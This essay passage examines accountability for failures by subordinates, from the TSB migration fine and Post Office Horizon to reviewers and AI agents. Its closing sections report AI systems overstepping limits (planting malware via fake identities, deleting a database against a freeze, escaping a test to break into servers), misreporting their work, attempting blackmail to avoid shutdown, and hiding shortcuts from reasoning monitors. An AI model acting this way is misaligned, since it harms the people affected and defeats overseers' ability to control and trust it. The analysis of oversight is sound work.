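The bank planned to migrate in November 2017 but fell behind. Abarca played a key part in postponing the move, and the PRA accepted that he and the bank never intended to go ahead before they were ready. But the services that TSB had moved early ran into problems. According to a passage of the notice that The Stack quotes, SABIS acknowledged eight weeks before the main migration that it had a gap in its controls that was "proving difficult to close".

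On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote a letter saying it was confident the system was ready. It noted that some tests were unfinished, and referred to confirmations it had received or expected from its most important subcontractors. Abarca then signed a statement to help the bank decide whether to proceed. In one paragraph, he said that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

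TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Their data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service and that the bank paid £32.7 million in redress.

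| What Abarca relied on | What the PRA thought was missing |
|---|---|
| SABIS's letter | Further investigation or challenge, because parts of the letter expressed intentions and expectations rather than completed work |
| The subcontractors' confirmations to SABIS, which contained caveats | A check on whether SABIS had examined them critically |
| Subcontractors' contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules | Evidence that the subcontractors were actually ready |
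| TSB's earlier assessment of SABIS | A formal reassessment after the early services ran into trouble |

The PRA set his fine at £116,600 and reduced it by 30%, to £81,620, because he agreed to settle. When it announced his penalty, the Bank of England noted that the two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank's fine was about 600 times what he paid.

Abarca could have taken the missing steps without inspecting the software himself. He could have asked for the subcontractors' confirmations, read the caveats and told the board which tests were still to come. These steps might not have prevented the failure, because its direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, which a better-documented letter might not have revealed. But the PRA only had to show that his precautions fell short of what was reasonable, and it concluded that his failings contributed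 to the disruption. Collecting statements from suppliers is therefore not enough to protect a manager.

### Few fines and favourable surveys

Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began and was the first for breaking a conduct rule specific to senior managers. The best-known individual cases concern Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him over a misleading account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so they provide little evidence about whether managers now supervise other people better.

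So few fines would be a weak deterrent on their own, but the regime has other effects. A supervisor worried about a bank's computers can ask the manager named on the map for an explanation without having to prove wrongdoing. Managers, like the podestà, also have to think about their next job, because a new employer must ask previous ones for references and a regulator may have to approve the appointment.

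The regulators' own evidence is favourable. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that respondents to a 2023 discussion paper broadly agreed that the regime is effective. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules have improved them. The regime was applied to banks in 2016 and extended to other firms in stages until 2019, so researchers could compare misconduct at firms that had joined with misconduct at similar firms that had not. That would be better evidence than a survey, although it would have to allow for misconduct that takes years to come to light.

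### Less paperwork from April 2026

Firms complained more about the administrative requirements than about the duty itself, and the two regulators relaxed some of those requirements in 2026. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April and the rest on 10 July.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary cover for a senior post | 12 weeks to apply and get approval | 12 weeks to apply; the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides |
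| Changes to statements and maps | Reported as they happened | Reported within six months, latest version only |
| Criminal record checks on candidates | Valid for three months | Valid for six months, and unnecessary for moves within a group |
| Certification of less senior staff | Some people needed several overlapping certificates | Overlaps removed, affecting about 15% of roles |

The FCA also raised some of the size thresholds for its most demanding requirements by 30% to account for inflation. A few firms wanted a larger increase, and others thought risk and complexity should count instead of size.

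Most respondents supported the changes because they would save time and money. Some wanted six months instead of twelve weeks to find a permanent replacement. The FCA answered that firms with good succession plans should not need that long, and that firms needing more time can apply for approval of an interim manager. Since the FCA has up to three months to decide an application, a stand-in could already serve for almost six months without approval. The conduct rules for senior managers apply to the stand-in during that time.

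Other respondents preferred the old way of reporting changes. They feared that firms would miss the new deadlines, or that the statements and the map would stop matching. These concerns have some merit. If a bank moves responsibility for a failing system from one manager to another and back within six months, the regulator may receive only the final version. The bank must keep the full record, so an investigator can still reconstruct what happened, but a supervisor may call the wrong person in the meantime.

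These changes do not affect the duty to take reasonable steps. A second phase could also change which posts fall under the regime and whether the certification of less senior staff continues in its present form. The Treasury wants to halve the regime's administrative burden and has consulted on letting firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. Firms would not have to wait to fill those posts, but regulators would lose the chance to question candidates before they take charge.

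### Why there is no head of AI on the map

The regime does not mention AI, so a bank has to work out which of its named managers answers for an AI system. In a 2022 discussion paper, the regulators asked whether their existing rules were enough to deal with AI risks. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises the replies, reports that respondents considered existing governance and the senior managers' rules sufficient. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee later examined the subject, both regulators maintained that firms did not need a separate senior post for AI.

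There is a good argument for holding existing managers responsible for the AI used in their areas, rather than a separate head of AI. A bank may use AI to approve loans, detect fraud and answer complaints, and it already has a named manager for each of those. The head of lending can change the lending criteria, hire more reviewers or stop using the software. A head of AI who could do none of these things would be responsible in name only, and the head of lending could blame that person for problems with lending.

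If responsibility for AI is left to existing posts, it may go to the wrong manager. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that in many firms the focus will fall on the chief operations officer, who normally looks after technology. That person may understand how a lending system runs without knowing whether its decisions are fair. Firms can divide the work among managers, but they then have to say where each manager's part ends. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to tell the FCA who oversees their AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using them.

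### From operator to observer

Managers can know what they are responsible for without knowing how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when the use of AI causes harm. Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, was already leading a review for its board of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) distinguished five roles a human can have when working with an AI system, and assessed how well the senior managers' rules would work in each.

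| Human role | Example | How the rules hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI summarises a product's terms on request | They work |
| Collaborator | Human and AI compare savings products together | They work |
| Consultant | The AI draws up a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | They work, but the human may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares a transfer and the human authorises it | Accountability is still clear, but oversight becomes harder |
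| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors the results | Meaningful human control is likely to be hard to demonstrate |

The named manager remains accountable in all five, but Mills gives several reasons why demonstrating reasonable steps becomes harder as AI systems take over more of the work. It may be unclear how a system reached a decision, its performance can change after the firm has tested it, and part of it may belong to a supplier that the firm doesn't control. An approver also needs enough time and information to refuse.

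Suppose a bank lets an AI agent rearrange customers' loan repayments within set limits. The manager in charge tests it in January and finds the plans affordable. In March the supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent starts offering people with irregular incomes plans they cannot keep up with. The bank discovers this in September. Much like the letter from SABIS, the January tests give the manager a reason for confidence but do not establish that the updated system worked.

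She had other options, such as requiring notice of updates, repeating the tests after each one, tracking missed payments among different groups of customers and keeping a way to stop the agent. An investigator could check from the bank's records whether she had done each of these. The observer's position therefore changes what counts as reasonable steps, but they can still be proved. Evidence that she tested the version in use and acted on the results would matter more than evidence that she read individual plans. She cannot easily tell how often to repeat the tests, or how many missed payments should make her stop the agent.

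Mills found that no firm wanted to replace the regime's model of accountability, and he agreed that it still applies. He recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and added that less opaque models and better testing tools might ease the problem. Firms disagreed about how much guidance they wanted. According to the industry body TheCityUK, some of its members favoured non-binding examples based on particular scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. Their caution is understandable, since a manager may treat detailed guidance as a checklist and overlook a new danger. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models since he started work in late 2025, so a checklist would also go out of date quickly.

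### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

In its March 2026 response to the Treasury Committee, the FCA promised to publish examples, and it did so on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms and on tests that firms carried out with its help. It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), and covers systems that firms buy as well as those they build. It adds no new rules.

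According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their own areas, and to get expert help where they need it. Human oversight should be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA also wants firms to monitor their systems continuously, train the people who oversee them and give staff a clear way to raise problems.

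Some firms began using AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge the system's decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, which is the mistake the manager with the January tests would be making. One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

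The FCA is also improving its own access to information. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said on the same day that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Customers won't complain about a near-miss because it harms nobody, so the regulator would otherwise be unlikely to hear of it.

The BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argued that the paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects. This seems fair for senior managers. The Treasury Committee had asked how much assurance they need, but most of the published examples concern failures that a careful manager would recognise anyway, such as putting a tool into use before anyone is in charge of it. The examples are less help to a manager who has tested a system, set limits and appointed reviewers, and wants to know whether that is enough.

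Many firms do not have to answer that question yet. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October, 86% of 196 respondents used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. Those uses are at the end of Mills's range where the existing rules work well. For managers further along that range, the TSB notice may be a more useful guide than the October examples, because in it the PRA described the information one manager had and explained why it was not enough.

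## How these arrangements fail

A regulator can penalize a manager only for failures it hears about, and it often depends on the manager's own organisation to report them. The organisation can therefore hide failures by manipulating its figures, as the columnist did by cutting a blanket in half to make up the count. Chinese officials appear to have done something similar when reporting deaths.

### Deaths that stop at the ceiling

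In the early 2000s, Chinese workers were more than ten times as likely to die at work as American or English workers. Provincial leaders won promotion mainly through economic growth, so they had little reason to slow down a dangerous mine. In 2004 the government gave each province a set of "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident, and a leader who exceeded one could expect to miss promotion. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300, where the 1,300th death carries no penalty for the leader but the next may stop his career.

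Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. In every category of accident, many results were at the ceiling or just below it, and far fewer were just above it.

Safer workplaces alone would not produce that pattern, because fatal accidents depend partly on luck. If deaths occur independently, a province that averages 1,300 a year will typically be about 36 (the square root of 1,300) above or below that average. With a ceiling of 1,300, it would exceed the ceiling in nearly half of all years. To be fairly sure of staying under, its leaders would have to make workplaces safe enough to average about 1,230 deaths, and the yearly totals would then spread out well below the ceiling instead of clustering just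 under it.

The timing also suggests manipulation, since Fisman says the figures show no such break even as late as the third quarter. Some of the change at the end of the year may have been real, because a leader close to the limit in December could shut the mines until January. But it is hard to see how closures could bring death totals so precisely to the ceiling. Fisman suspects officials found some way to adjust the figures, though he doesn't think they hid bodies. He compares this with reports that Chicago police, under pressure to reduce homicides, had reclassified some as natural deaths.

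None of this shows how much of the 45% was real. The bunching is evidence that officials changed some numbers, but a province could have saved hundreds of lives and then reclassified the last five deaths. Anyone who relied on the official count could tell that the ceilings had changed something, but not how many people were still dying.

Fisman advises anyone designing such a scheme to imagine being the official and work out how they would respond, both by improving safety and by altering the figures. (Developers who penalize AI models for admitting to shortcuts have run into a similar problem.) In China, that exercise would have raised doubts about letting a single death decide a career. A penalty that grew gradually with the number of deaths would reduce the benefit of hiding the 1,301st, though officials would still gain a little from hiding any death. Comparing the count with hospital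 or insurance records would help more, as long as the same officials did not also control those records.

### Subpostmasters and the Horizon software

Hidden deaths make the responsible person look better than he should. At the British Post Office, a faulty computer system made innocent people look like thieves.

The Post Office is a state-owned company with more than 11,000 branches. Subpostmasters run most of them under contract, often inside their own shops. From 1999 the company introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a firm that became part of Fujitsu, and all branches had to use it. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some of the supplier's employees knew this could happen before the system reached branches.

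The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these shortfalls. *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the first main ruling in a lawsuit by about 550 people, records the company's position that subpostmasters had to pay unless they could prove they were not responsible for the shortfall. The six claimants whose cases the court examined in detail said they had tried to investigate but couldn't, because of how Horizon worked and how the Post Office behaved. One of them, Alan Bates, who had experience with computers, asked for more training, but the Post Office told him he was not entitled to any.

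Suppose Horizon shows that £5,000 is missing. The subpostmaster can pay it, which makes the figure look correct. She can hope the error reverses itself and sign the accounts as if the money were there, but that is the crime of false accounting. Or she can dispute the figure, but to do that she needs records that the Post Office and Fujitsu hold. The claimants believed the Post Office had told them that no other branch had such problems, which would have made a software fault seem less likely.

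The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales until 2013, while other authorities prosecuted in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Many were charged with both theft and false accounting, and he has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting. A theft conviction would probably have meant immediate imprisonment, which a guilty plea to false accounting might avoid. An innocent person could therefore have good reason to plead guilty, and anyone who took such pleas as proof that Horizon worked was badly misled.

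Besides prosecuting subpostmasters, the Post Office suspended thousands and ended many of their contracts. Some went bankrupt, and some were abused by neighbours who believed they had stolen from the local post office. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not establish the cause of every death but considers the connection a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

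Fraser ruled for the claimants on their main arguments in two judgments in 2019, but most of the convictions stood for several more years. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* recounts that a 2024 television drama about Bates's campaign caused public outrage and led to legislation exonerating those convicted. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

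Deciding who at the top was responsible has taken much longer. Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. By law, his inquiry cannot determine criminal or civil liability. He has not yet published the volumes that trace who knew what and when, and in July he said they were some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. Detectives expect to have files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028, if they get enough staff (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*).

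Fraser's remedy was to make the Post Office investigate apparent losses. The Post Office's *Common Issues Judgment* explains to subpostmasters that they are liable only for losses caused by their own or their assistants' negligence, carelessness or error. Before asking them for money, the company must investigate fairly and establish that it has suffered a genuine loss. It must also explain the relevant transactions, and may not conceal known bugs, similar problems at other branches or its ability to alter branch data remotely.

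This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records, as the original British banking rules would have done. The Post Office and the Australian government, in its Robodebt scheme, instead put it on people who could not see how the computer had reached its figures.

### The nearest human operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame an operator for the failure of a system that he or she barely controlled. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

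One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the gauge the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission later described the poor control room and the managers' lax attitudes, but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

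Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 also made things worse before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers watching automated systems fly, and the crew had a little over four minutes to understand what was happening. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American regulations nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, much as the Navy does with a captain. After the collisions of 2017, however, the Navy also removed commanders who were based ashore.

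Horizon is a more extreme case. Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, and the operators she describes had usually made some mistake. Many subpostmasters had made none, and they lost money and freedom as well as their reputations. A better-designed control room might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but subpostmasters also needed someone to believe them when they reported that the figures were wrong.

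### Six radiation overdoses and many hands

Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while indicating that it had not, so the technician would give another dose. Elish points out that investigators had traced the fault to the software by the time the public reports appeared, nearly two years after the first overdose.

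Clearing the technicians did not settle who was responsible. Programmers had made the error. Engineers had left out the physical safety locks that, on an earlier model, had stopped overdoses and so hidden a similar error. The safety analysts had not allowed for software errors, and the manufacturer's managers were slow to believe the first reports. Each could point to something another person should have caught. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case in 1996 to illustrate what Dennis Thompson had called "the problem of many hands".

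Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He rejected two common answers. Blaming whoever is at the top often misses the people who made the difference, and a leader can "take responsibility" as a ritual, without facing any consequences. Blaming the whole group treats someone who objected the same as someone who pushed the decision through.

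His own answer was to judge each official individually. Officials are responsible if the outcome would not have happened without what they did or failed to do, and if they did not act in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can meet this test at once, and none of them is less responsible because others meet it too. Ignorance does not excuse officials who should have realized that a kind of mistake was likely, even if they did not foresee the particular one.

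Thompson's test is fairly clear about the safety locks, because software errors were common enough in the 1980s that anyone who decided to rely on software alone should have expected some. It is less useful for judging the programmers, who may have worked as carefully as others in the trade and expected someone else to test the result.

Critics argue that many small, excusable lapses can add up to a disaster for which no individual deserves much blame. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the philosopher Philip Pettit therefore argues for holding the organisation responsible as well. He discusses the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the captain could not see them from the bridge, and the company had turned down requests for a warning light.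 The manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because English law required that at least one person senior enough to represent the company also be guilty.

Parliament changed that in 2007. A company can now be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure that caused a death. Companies therefore no longer gain an advantage by spreading decisions among many people. But a company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders bear the fine, so the law gives individual managers a weaker motive to prevent deaths than Thompson's approach would.

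Thompson later put more weight on making particular people responsible in advance for finding and correcting defects in how an organisation works. The British banks' responsibilities maps do something similar. Someone with that duty on the Therac-25 could not have shifted the blame to the programmers, because it would have been his or her job to check whether anybody had tested their work.

### Reviewers who approve what the computer suggests

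Many organisations try to avoid these problems by having a person check each decision that a computer recommends. That works only if the reviewer notices mistakes, and rare mistakes are the hardest to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If the benefits office manager also missed 30% of faults, finding a rare one would take about 43,000 random checks instead of about 30,000. The miss rate for something that rare could well be higher.

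People also defer to the computer's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

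Training people to judge AI output critically may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given written cases along with a language model's advice. All of them had taken a course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct. The experiment was small, and the effect could be smaller or larger in practice, because doctors can question and examine real patients again but have less time to think on a busy ward.

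How much work it takes to disagree also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 2,800 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. Requiring reviewers to justify each departure from the computer's recommendation, though meant as a safeguard, likewise makes approving less work than rejecting.

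Airports deal with screeners' inattention by occasionally adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The same method could work for benefit claims. If a manager adds 20 claims with known faults to a reviewer's files and the reviewer approves six of them, the manager learns that the checks miss roughly 30% of such faults. The reviewer also sees faults often enough to keep looking for them. The test claims have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the tests.

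### A target of one per cent

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they let a government adopt a dubious algorithm by promising that a human will make the final decision. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that human.

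Green proposes that before the agency adopts a system, it must show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This would be slow, and experiments on oversight may not predict how staff will behave two years later. But it would let people reject the system before it is in use, whereas a reviewer can usually reject only one recommendation at a time.

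American health insurers' use of the tool nH Predict shows how little power a reviewer may have. The tool uses records of earlier patients to estimate how many days an elderly patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, which makes the tool, became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told NaviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, down from 3%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

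For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to the average of many patients, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have to cut nearly a week from other patients' stays. A case manager with this target may read every file carefully, see that a prediction is wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it.

UnitedHealth says that it uses the tool as a guide, not to decide what to cover. Patients' families have sued the company, and in February 2025 a federal judge let their contract claims go ahead while dismissing others. The families allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure can't be applied to all refusals. More worryingly, the families allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the company could learn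 little about the other refusals from complaints, and it had told the staff who might have noticed the mistakes to stay close to the prediction.

### Whether imperfect blame is better than none

Even if all of this is true, there is still a case for blaming somebody. Investigators will rarely establish exactly who could have done what, and if nobody is penalized until they do, nobody has much reason to prevent the next failure. Justice Frankfurter defended Dotterweich's conviction in much this way. A responsible person who faces some unfair blame may at least take precautions, such as buying the warning light or testing the eggs.

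Some evidence suggests that badly designed incentives can do more good than harm. *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits* examined a firm that began to reward higher output more steeply. Workers gamed the new pay thresholds, but the extra output was worth far more than the cost of the gaming. In China, Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives to improve safety. Those officials were closer to the mines and building sites and could do more to make them safer. They were also closer to the records, so manipulation could account for part of the larger fall. The workers in the first study could earn rewards by working harder, unlike someone who takes the blame for another person's software.

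The defence depends on blaming someone who can fix the problem. Suppose a bug creates a false shortfall of £2,000 in each of 100 branches, and finding and fixing it would cost £150,000. If the subpostmasters pay, the Post Office collects £200,000 that it never lost, so it has no financial reason to look for the bug. The subpostmasters have a strong reason to want it fixed but no access to the software. Under Fraser's ruling, the Post Office would have to investigate before it could collect anything. If each investigation cost £2,000, it would spend £200,000 and recover nothing, so fixing the bug would be cheaper.

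## How AI systems differ from human subordinates

A podestà could answer for guards he did not watch because they feared a fine or the gallows, he could dismiss them, and the people they robbed could complain. The city's registers recorded much of what his household had done, and one thieving guard did not mean that every guard was a thief. The later arrangements rest on much the same five assumptions: subordinates fear punishment, the superior can stop them, bad news can reach the superior, records exist, and subordinates fail independently of one another. These assumptions hold imperfectly for people, as the Chinese death figures and the Horizon prosecutions showed. Some hold less well for AI systems than for people, and others hold much better.

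### Subordinates with nothing to lose

A caseworker who takes a bribe risks a fine and the loss of their job and reputation. An *AI agent*, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using software tools and accounts, faces none of these risks. In Becker's terms, its expected penalty is therefore zero, however often anyone checks.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that the law could still deter AI agents directly. Agents pursue goals and change course when one route becomes slow or difficult, so they should also respond to legal penalties that make their goals harder to reach, whether or not they are conscious. In a simulation that Arbel and colleagues built, language models change their choices as the expected payoffs change. They also point out that if a Wal-Mart employee murdered someone, it would be odd if the law could punish only Wal-Mart.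 The employee knew about the plan and could easily have prevented the murder, whereas the company might have had no warning.

The simulation suggests that models can take a penalty into account when they know about it. It is weaker evidence that a penalty would deter an agent halfway through a real task. A fine also matters only to an agent that needs the money for something.

Developers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, which is more direct and thorough than any retraining a benefits office can give a caseworker. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic then modified its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). But most organisations that use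 AI agents buy them from a developer, so their managers usually can't retrain the model, though they can change an agent's instructions and permissions or switch supplier.

Something like a fear of exposure may also affect what models do. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Google's model rejected a plan to hijack a compiler, a program that turns code into working software. Its stated reason was that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That is reassuring only if the model always expects somebody to look. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Google models did. A model that can tell a test from real work might be careful only in the test, like a caseworker who knows which claims the manager checks.

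### Telling an agent to stop, and making it stop

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve data. When its first attempts failed, the model tried to get malware into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to do this. Arbel and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a coding agent deleted a company database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes.

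When an instruction fails, an operator can still end the program or cancel its passwords. Neither step requires the agent's cooperation, much as taking away a police officer's gun works regardless of his temper. This gives the operator more control than a captain has over a crew, as long as the agent cannot interfere with the shutdown. That condition matters because, in simulations, some models have attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

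Speed is a bigger problem for most operators. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident as a campaign of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. At that rate, the model would have taken about 27 more actions in the ten minutes an operator might have needed to notice and react.

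Users can in principle review every step an agent takes, but Arbel and colleagues observe that most software engineers let the agent finish and look only at the result. This gives them little real control. A manager who wants more control has to set limits in advance, for example by having the system suspend any agent that tries to delete more than ten records or contact an address outside the company.

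### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. Managers never had this kind of access to a caseworker's thinking. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating on programming tasks than watching only its actions and answers, and that a weaker model can do the reading. The monitor also gets this information directly, rather than through layers of supervisors who each lose some of it.

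Google found out by accident how easily a model's written reasoning can deteriorate as a source of information. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended) applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A manager who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working well.

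Officials who face a death ceiling have a motive to hide deaths, but a model can learn to hide shortcuts without one. If training penalises shortcuts that appear in the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking them or by leaving them out of its reasoning, and training favours both equally. Google therefore avoids training its models directly against its monitors, and has urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

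That precaution may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple, artificial settings where researchers penalized a model only for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. This suggests that training a customer-service agent never to tell customers about its mistakes might also make those mistakes harder for its owner to find. Mowshowitz cites a mitigating fact from Google's safety report: Argon does worse on hard tasks when it tries to get past a monitor of its reasoning, though it can often succeed.

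An agent's account of its actions also needs checking. After deleting the database, the coding agent wrongly said that nobody could recover the data.

People can still delay the news of what an AI system has done. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June 2026, but the public learned of it only 14 weeks later, on 24 September, when the prime minister announced it and complained that the company had taken too long to tell his government. The delay had nothing to do with how the model reasoned.

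### Logs that nobody has read

Auditors at Reggio had to reconstruct 28 months of government from registers and the memories of 111 complainants. The operator of an AI system can record every instruction it receives, every file it opens and every message it sends. If the system assesses claims, the operator can also give the same version the same claim a thousand times, or change only the claimant's nationality to see whether the answer changes. These tests would not work on a caseworker, who would remember the first claim.

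Full logs are useful only if somebody examines them. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises in which they had been told that their targets were fictional. Reading 141,000 runs at six minutes each would take one person working full time about seven years, so a review on this scale has to rely largely on software.

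The operator should also keep the logs where the agent cannot change them. Bologna prosecuted a notary for replacing pages in a grain register, and an agent with permission to tidy up files could damage the logs just as badly without intending to deceive anyone.

### One fault in every copy

Suppose each of the benefits office's 400 caseworkers has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new rule. On average four of them will, and the chance that even 20 will is tiny. Now suppose 400 copies of one AI system do the work, with a 1% chance that the system misapplies the rule. If it does, all 400 copies get it wrong. The average number of errors is still four, but the office has to be able to cope with 400 at once. An employer can average accidents across a large workforce, as Sykes noted, but this helps little if they all happen together.

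A shared fault is easier to find and fix, though. If it affects one claim in twenty, 40 random checks have an 87% chance of including an example on the first day. The office can then correct every copy at once instead of retraining 400 people. It can also run the old claims through the corrected system to find everyone it owes money. A faulty update reaches every copy just as quickly, which is a good reason to test updates on a few claims first. Some faults will still be rare and scattered, because the copies work on different material and their answers vary partly by chance.

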